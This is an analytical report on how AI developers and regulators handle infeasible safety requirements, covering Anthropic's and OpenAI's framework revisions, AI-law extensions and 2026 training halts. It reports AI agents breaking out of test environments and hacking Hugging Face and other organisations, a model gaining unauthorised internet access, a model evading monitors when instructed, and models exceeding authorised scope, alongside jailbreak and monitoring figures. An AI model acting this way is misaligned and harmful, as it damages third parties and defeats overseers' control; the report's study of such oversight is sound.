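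In 2015, with the work far from finished, several large railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and the affected chemicals before the deadline, since continuing past it would break the law. Stopping is what a safety rule requires of a company that cannot comply, but the warning also put pressure on Congress, because many commuter trains run on tracks that freight railways own and cities need chlorine to purify their water.

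In late October, two months before the deadline, Congress gave way and extended it to the end of 2018, with up to two further years for railways that reached certain milestones. The railways finished in December 2020. No one can tell how many would have finished by 2015 if they had expected no extension. While the work was unfinished, eight people died when a passenger train derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015, and federal investigators concluded that train control would have prevented the accident.

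### A safeguard that a developer's own policy forced

Karnofsky cites the classifiers that Anthropic built against jailbreaks as an example of a forcing rule succeeding in AI. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. A language model uses the list to generate many thousands of example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier screens the user's messages, and another screens the model's answer as it appears.

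The first version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a revised version had cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. The revision raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased the computing power needed to run the model by nearly 24%.

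Anthropic's policy put pressure on its researchers without threatening to close the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he and others who designed such policies expected developers to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety. The policy also assigned one senior official to track every decision that might weaken the defence, across departments with other priorities.

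The same forcing failed at the next level, which required protection from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky reports that the earlier urgency disappeared. Staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security step by step and hope that slower AI progress or a government pause would delay the requirement. As with the converter and the early electric car, a demanding target seems to have produced more effort when engineers could see a way to reach it.

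Rules that force invention can also direct effort to the wrong place. To meet its third-level security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures such as egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its network, so that large files of model weights would take longer to steal. Karnofsky considers these controls a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected it more generally.

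Karnofsky had argued for replacing the policy, so his praise for one of its effects carries some weight. It is harder to know what Anthropic would have done without the policy. OpenAI introduced comparable monitoring for biological risks in 2025, but it also had a safety framework, so its example doesn't show what a leading developer without one would have done.

### Extensions and feasibility clauses in AI law

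The largest extension in AI law so far is the European Union's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026. It postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Most were due to apply from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

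The main argument for delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. The rule-makers were therefore partly responsible for the feasibility gap, because companies could not show that they met standards that did not yet exist. The Commission had first proposed tying the starting date to the completion of the standards, with a latest possible date, but the adopted law sets fixed dates.

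The extension covers every provider, including any that was ready to comply in 2026. It does not require companies to show that they tried to comply, or to reach milestones as the American railways had to. A company that invested early in compliance has gained little by doing so, which is the problem the judges foresaw for Ford. Colorado also delayed its AI act for everyone. The legislature passed the act in 2024 to take effect in February 2026, and in August 2025 postponed it to the end of June 2026.

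A feasibility clause, such as the words "technically feasible" in the AI Act's duty to mark synthetic content, relaxes a requirement without a new law or an application for an exemption. No watermark survives every deliberate attempt to remove it, so a provider whose marks fail under a strong attack may still be complying. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus gives providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026.

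In principle, such a clause gets stricter without being amended. If one provider develops a mark that survives paraphrasing, robust marking becomes feasible and regulators can expect it from everyone. But the clause also reduces the reward for developing such a mark. Providers that invent nothing can keep citing the limits of existing methods, and a provider that does invent something may prefer not to disclose how well it works. The Clean Air Act was harsher when technology was missing, because a company that proved its case could get only a one-year extension from the EPA.

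### Comparing the terms of relief

The table compares several forms of relief by what the rule-maker demands in return.

| Relief | Who must show that compliance is infeasible | When it ends | What is public | Duties in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the 1975 car limits | The manufacturer; the EPA must then justify any contrary prediction | After one year, unless Congress grants more | Hearings and decision | Interim limits, with converters in California |
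| Cellulosic biofuel waivers | No company; the EPA forecasts production | Each year, with no limit on renewals | Forecast and revised target | Buy the reduced volume, or credits |
| Train control extension | No one until 2018; after that, each railway had to show that it had reached its milestones | 2018, or 2020 at the latest | Plans and progress reports | Install equipment, obtain radio frequencies, train staff |
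| Digital Omnibus | No company | December 2027 or August 2028 | The new dates | None of the postponed duties |
| "Technically feasible" marking | The Act sets no application procedure | No end date | No required public finding | Whatever marking is feasible |

When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. In 1973, the court gave the EPA part of that burden after finding that a needless one-year delay would do little harm. By the same reasoning, a regulator would have good grounds to make the developer prove its whole case if an AI model might help someone cause mass deaths, because a mistaken exemption could be far worse than a mistaken refusal. Under that rule, a developer in Karnofsky's grey zone would get no exemption.

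An end date holds only if lawmakers leave it alone. The Clean Air Act allowed the 1975 limits to be suspended for one year, and Congress extended that to five or six. The judges nevertheless thought that a limited "safety valve" made the rest of a strict rule easier to enforce, because the regulator would not have to choose between forcing a shutdown and abandoning the rule.

Public applications give the regulator information it could not easily get by itself. Lee Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* studies how the EPA's assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 created knowledge for the agency, manufacturers, their suppliers and consumer advocates. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to challenge a company that exaggerates its difficulties. AI developers would probably object that publishing the evidence would help attackers or competitors, and they would often be right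 about security details. A regulator could still publish that it had granted an exemption, for how long and on what conditions.

A company that can get an exemption has less need to pretend that it complies, but it has a reason to understate what it can do, to run few tests of promising methods, or to report the results badly. Ruckelshaus complained that car makers had seldom repeated tests, even when the results were odd, and had rarely explained why a system failed. He did not accuse them of bad faith, and the court found that they had submitted all the data there was. Even so, a requirement to show good-faith effort is hard to enforce if the company decides which experiments to run.

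Interim duties partly solve this problem. When Ruckelshaus required converters in California, the companies had to find out whether their factories could produce them, so he no longer had to settle that question by argument. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release a model to a small group of verified customers for a fixed period, while the developer tests a new safeguard at that scale. The regulator would see how the safeguard performs, and the developer would earn some revenue without the full benefit of an unrestricted release.

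None of these conditions binds a developer that can simply rewrite its own requirement, as California's SB 53 allows.

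## Rewriting or reinterpreting the requirement

Developers can change safety requirements they wrote themselves. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best-documented example, because the company published each version and one of the people behind the largest change has explained it at length.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. In the first version (September 2023), Anthropic wrote that following this scheme implied a commitment to pause whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It later described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

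The promise to pause always had an exception, which widened over time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but said it would also press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

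On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard, ASL-3, which had covered theft by the company's own employees. The new text excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined to include anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirement.

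Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's public change log. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* suggests that it settled a real disagreement among staff about what the standard meant. The company chose the weaker reading, a requirement that Karnofsky calls achievable but not very ambitious. He thinks Anthropic could probably have met it without the controls on how fast data can leave its network, which were its main security project at this level.

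Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, removing the language about pausing and moving several requirements into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone. One of them is RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to stop most operations by state hackers. Anthropic still commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

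| Version | What Anthropic promised if safeguards fell short | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay release | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor |
| October 2024 | Not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe | A competitor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| May 2025 | The same, but ASL-3 security no longer covers employees who can reach the weights | The same |
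| February 2026 | No general promise to pause; keep existing protections and report the risk | Stronger safeguards already depend on what competitors do |

The new version also changed a threshold that Anthropic was close to. The old policy required an "affirmative case" that risks were acceptable for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In the same month as the new version, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. The only remaining threshold for AI research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The affirmative case became an industry-wide recommendation.

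Anthropic replaced the old promises with two kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall risk from its public models and from internal models that it thinks add significantly to that risk. It also explains why it decided to continue. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, such as launching research projects that might achieve unprecedented security. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and says that missing them would reflect poorly on it, but they are not hard commitments.

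### Karnofsky's argument for the change

Karnofsky mainly argues that an unreachable requirement distorts a company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or a drastic slowdown, because the matching safeguards were "not close to achievable". He thought this could do extreme damage to the company with little benefit to the public. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

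He doubts that a pause by one company would have made the world safer. Some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity, and they might have found it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He expects that a company that stopped to raise the alarm would look deluded in his grey zone, where a developer can prove neither safety nor danger. He also thinks a company close to winning a race is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down. He can imagine circumstances that would justify a pause by Anthropic alone, but he can't define them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

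Karnofsky argues that a commitment is useful only if the people who write it correctly predict what will reduce risk. If they are wrong, the staff who care most about safety spend their time on compliance, and people who think a rule unreasonable try to satisfy its letter. Anthropic had derived its old goals from what would make the risk low, without asking whether it could achieve them. For the Roadmap, it asked who would have to do each task and whether those people thought it possible. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, which he would finish faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

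Anthropic could have kept its old policy until the gap became urgent and then used the exception. Karnofsky thinks this would have set a worse example, because other developers would have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient and that nobody would react. He also thought the change was overdue, because the old policy was distorting the company's work every day.

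His description of the pressure is useful evidence because it doesn't flatter his employer. But he has a personal interest in the company, since he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. His belief that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls is harder to rely on, because someone under pressure may not notice how it affects their judgment.

### The critics, and a mixed verdict

Some critics regard the change as a broken promise. One wrote in a comment published with *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says he also told employees that no company could protect its weights from state-backed hackers and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it, but almost all of them dismissed this.

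Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. When he helped design such policies in 2023, he already thought protection against states was unachievable if AI progressed very quickly. He supported the goal anyway because he hoped agreement on what was desirable would lead to regulation, and that developers would "figure something out" if it did not. He did not expect outsiders to treat the policy as a fixed promise.

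Other critics argued that people had relied on the promise when choosing jobs, although Karnofsky replied that he had seen few concrete examples of this. A more basic objection is that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer breaks a public promise. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Under the old policy, if the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could either pause and fall behind, or use its exception and argue that its model added little to the risk from other companies' models. They think it is better to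 drop the promise openly than to keep one the company would not follow.

Williams and Freund also point out that the new documents depend largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Karnofsky defends this high threshold by saying that hardly any suitable reviewers exist, and adds that Anthropic is seeking reviews earlier than it has to. Williams and Freund reply that a firm commitment to use outside reviewers would encourage people to set up organisations that can do the reviews.

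### Candour against constraint

Both sides describe a real drawback, and an example shows what their disagreement depends on. Suppose ten models cross a dangerous threshold. Under a policy that requires a pause, pressure leads the company to admit to only five of the crossings, and it pauses for one of those five. Under a policy that requires only a report, it admits to nine and carries on with all of them. Suppose also that governments or customers step in for a certain share of the cases where the company admits to a crossing but carries on.

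The reporting policy then stops more models if that share is above one in five. If the company would have paused every time, the share has to be above five in nine. The case for version 3.0 is therefore strongest if Anthropic was unlikely to pause and outsiders are likely to act on its reports.

Karnofsky is confident about the first condition, since he does not believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. His argument is weaker on the second. He expects that nobody would have reacted if Anthropic had used its old exception, even though the company would have had to announce that it was going ahead without the promised safeguards. It is not obvious why a Risk Report with the same message would have more effect, and Williams and Freund also doubt that it would.

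Some evidence suggests that Anthropic became more candid under the new policy. Under the old one, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold. When it reported on Claude Mythos Preview under the new policy in spring 2026, it largely stopped arguing that its model was too weak to be dangerous, as Karnofsky would predict. But Mythos Preview was also more capable, so Anthropic might have had to drop that argument under the old policy too.

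The new policy has not removed the pressure altogether. If Anthropic reported that a model was too dangerous, the result could still be lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. Anthropic's directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve a report if the decision to continue is based partly on the model adding little to existing risk. They will face the same commercial pressure as the staff who wrote the report.

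A requirement can still constrain a developer that has the power to revise it. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. He describes a similar effect from the public report that Anthropic wrote when it activated its ASL-3 protections. When staff wanted to change how the classifiers worked or exempt a customer from them, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Nothing prohibited these changes, but having to explain them made people more careful.

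The May 2025 amendment probably met much less resistance, since it changed a technical definition that few people outside the company had read. A developer will keep a revisable requirement as long as meeting it is less trouble than publicly changing it. For Anthropic, building classifiers against jailbreaks was less trouble than a public change, but keeping out state-backed hackers was not. Developers are therefore most likely to change a revisable requirement when it furthest exceeds what available methods can achieve, which may also be when the danger is greatest.

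### OpenAI's clause about rival developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

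Fortune (2025) interpreted OpenAI's new policy to mean that the company would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. The magazine contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier policy of not releasing any model above "medium" risk. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the earlier limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and the new policy still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

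The conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's old exception in some ways. Two companies with the same clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But both could lower their safeguards towards those of a third company that had few or none. The test of overall risk doesn't fully prevent this. If five developers each reason that their model adds only a little to the existing danger, all five may lower their safeguards, and the total increase in risk could be large.

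The same revision removed persuasion from the abilities that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI said that persuasion's risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and monitoring instead. The revision also added a category for AI that speeds up AI research, so it did not only weaken the framework.

OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework left its central standard vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found the proposed safeguards against misuse sensible but considered it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist.

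### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Vague or awkward wording also lets a company reinterpret a requirement without rewriting it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied that rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by using the model without the required misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model causing harm on its own initiative.

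OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

The framework's text offers some support to both sides, but on a literal reading the Midas Project is right. The framework lists thresholds, risks and safeguards in separate columns of a table. For High cybersecurity ability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The autonomy condition that OpenAI cited appears only in the risk column, where the company explains that an autonomous model with such skills might escape its sandbox or disable monitoring.

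The rule's purpose lends some support to OpenAI's reading. The row for High biological ability requires no safeguards against misalignment, and autonomy is the only reason the table gives for treating cybersecurity differently. But OpenAI could have corrected the table before releasing the model, since it wrote the framework and SB 53 allows amendments. Instead, it relied on what it had meant, and so avoided both the safeguards and a public amendment. The law gives the company a reason to argue this way, because a disputed interpretation is easier to defend than an admitted violation.

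### The framework rewrite of August 2026

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity ability until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard. It said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might already have done so. Eleven days later, it announced that it would revise the framework. The other reason for the revision was a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated back to 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026)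 reports that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do.

The changes announced that day made OpenAI's practices stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for risky workloads and automated monitoring of all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. Rewriting a requirement can therefore make it stricter, as happened here after an accident showed that the old requirement left out an important danger.

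OpenAI did not finish the new framework before it released the model. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk "under our Preparedness Framework". According to the post, the safeguards must cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. One could regard this as the missing specification, although OpenAI declared it met in the same post.

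The framework has no figure that would let an outsider decide whether Astra's results were good enough, so much was left to judgement. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the model missed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, the day of release, reported that Astra stayed within its permitted limits more reliably than its predecessor, but was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

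On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described such safety arguments as part of the company's process, along with a review before each stage from research to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by then. In practice, it replaced parts of its policy through blog posts, which makes it hard to tell exactly which requirements applied to Astra.

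The law may constrain these changes less than it appears to. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how OpenAI's practices match California's act and the EU's Code of Practice. The company described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If regulators treat only the compliance documents as legally binding, a company can weaken its more ambitious policy without breaking the law or having to justify the change.

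### Weak commitments that feasibility does not explain

Infeasibility explains only some of the weakness in companies' safety frameworks. The non-profit SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade after the October 2024 revision of its framework because Anthropic had replaced some precise thresholds and safeguards with more general descriptions. When Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI later scored twelve companies' frameworks, the highest score was only about a third of the available marks. They found that a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score about half. At least one company had already committed to each of those practices, so the others could hardly claim that doing the same was impossible.

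Changes in score can mislead, however, because a company can lose points for removing a promise it was never going to keep and gain them for making a new one. Critics would have scored Anthropic's old security goals well for ambition, though the company had no realistic plan for meeting them.

### Earlier cases in spaceflight and schools

NASA repeatedly accepted damage that its design requirements did not allow. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but engineers found erosion on one after the shuttle's second flight in 1981. NASA's rules also required a dependable backup seal. In 1982, the agency recognised that the joint did not have one, so in March 1983 it waived the requirement.

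As more rings came back damaged, engineers calculated how much erosion a ring could survive and treated anything less as acceptable. On one flight, a ring had eroded by a third of its radius, and NASA described the remainder as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. In July 1985, NASA formally made the problem a barrier to launch, but a manager waived the barrier for every later flight. On the unusually cold morning of 28 January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger's seven astronauts died.

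The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions leading up to the Challenger launch and argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed the risk was acceptable. Each safe return had made the next exception easier to justify, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it accepted a known weakness in its safeguards because earlier, less capable models had done no harm.

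The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, gave American states a clear reason to lower their own standards. It required them to make every pupil proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014. Schools that fell behind faced sanctions, but each state could decide what counted as proficient.

In 2009, the National Center for Education Statistics compared the states' pass marks on the scale of a national test. Between 2005 and 2007, 15 states lowered their fourth- or eighth-grade standard in at least one subject, while eight raised at least one. Some of these changes may have had other causes, such as a switch to a new test. No state reached the target, and from 2012 the federal government exempted most states from it. Congress replaced the law in 2015.

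The national test exposed the states' lower standards because the states did not control it. AI frameworks are harder to compare, since each company defines its own thresholds and runs most of its own tests. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute can give different developers' models the same tests, but it needs access to the models before release. Even then, a shared measure of ability would not show how much protection each company considers enough.

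## Halting training or release

A developer that can't meet a safety requirement can stop work until it can, rather than rewrite the requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this more than once in 2026. Most of their halts applied to particular kinds of training or testing, while the companies continued other research and kept selling existing models.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

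In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in the test had joined the attack. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and OpenAI acknowledged about a week later, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

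Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each job separately, restarting some under new controls and requiring changes to others before they could restart.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced a second halt for a different reason. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter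 security controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but it did not give the dates. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many of the jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly so that OpenAI could check how the models behaved. Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved paused jobs into more secure environments.

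On 18 August, OpenAI said that it wanted to validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment" before restarting the largest run, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

A written rule required part of this halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The framework itself calls for a halt, but OpenAI let some Astra training continue under its new controls. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the model was Critical, or that the new controls were the required safeguards. It cited the break-in and the evidence about Astra, but no rule, as reasons for the two-week pause on other models.

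OpenAI also introduced a more exact rule for stopping individual jobs. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. There is no comparable rule for deciding when a large training run may restart.

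### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to another problem, the probing of government websites by OpenAI's agents.

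Reports disagree about when the model got online. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while the Press Trust of India gave 20 September. OpenAI's post of 23 October supports the later date. In a passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September.

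Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents got out of isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents. It said the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

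This pause gave OpenAI time to find and close gaps that it might otherwise have carried into the next training run. But OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results itself. When it paused, it said only that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. It publicly explained the restart three weeks after training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a separate review but had not verified OpenAI's repairs to them.

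During the September pause, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. KTVU's report does not mention a written rule behind the decision or a test the model must pass before release.

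### Anthropic's summer pause and delayed training run

KTVU reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outside parties. It had also paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, but not in lower-risk ones.

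Anthropic's next halt, which did not follow an incident, was a delay to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large dataset. Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone it further if needed.

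The delay stopped one large training run. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company used the time for safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

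No published rule required this delay, since Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause in February. The company raised its own standard and then stopped because it fell short. Six weeks is enough time to fix known weaknesses and move work onto better-protected computers, but far too little to reach RAND's highest security level. Either the new standard is lower than that level, or the delay will last much longer.

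At about the same time, Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model to do more testing and strengthen its monitoring, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It postponed the release of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. It also began an experimental 14-day waiting period during which it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends.

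### Partial halts and withdrawn products

A developer can also release a model without its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after pausing much of its internal work with the model. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen that access through a programme called Daybreak, but has set no public standard for doing so.

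A restricted release costs the developer much less than a full halt, because most customers don't need the missing functions. But the restrictions have to withstand jailbreaks, so part of the original gap between the safety requirements and what available methods can achieve remains.

Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, and the Trump administration said it could return when Anthropic had fixed a particular jailbreak. *AI #173*, a commentary from the seventh day of the outage, called this impossible. It argued that a model skilled at writing secure code can also attack insecure code, and that no filter can separate the two abilities precisely enough. By this reasoning, Anthropic would have to either stop trying to block such requests or remove much of the model's ability to program.

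If this is right, the government made the model's return depend on a requirement that no method could meet. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the demand did not keep this line of models off the market for long. The government may have accepted less than a complete fix.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. The Garante's objections included a recent data breach, a lack of legal grounds for training on personal data, and the absence of any check on users' ages. In April, it published conditions for lifting the order.

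One of the Garante's conditions for resuming service was that people must be able to have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically infeasible. OpenAI replied that correction was impossible for the time being and offered erasure. Because the condition allowed for this, OpenAI could admit the limitation and still resume service. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after it went offline, with clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI still had to build a proper age check.

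### Triggers, length and cost

| Halt | Trigger | Length | Public condition for restarting | Written requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in; Astra possibly Critical | Two weeks for some training; largest run on hold until 28 August | More evidence of alignment, with no amount given | Preparedness Framework for Astra; none cited for other models |
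| OpenAI, September 2026 | Model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | None cited |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Open-ended | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Apparently, break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Company raised its own standard | At least six weeks | Company satisfied with its progress | Its own new standard |
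| GPT-6 Astra, hacking functions only | Model reached Critical | Open-ended | None; OpenAI plans wider access | Preparedness Framework |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak | At least a week | Fix the jailbreak | US government's demand |
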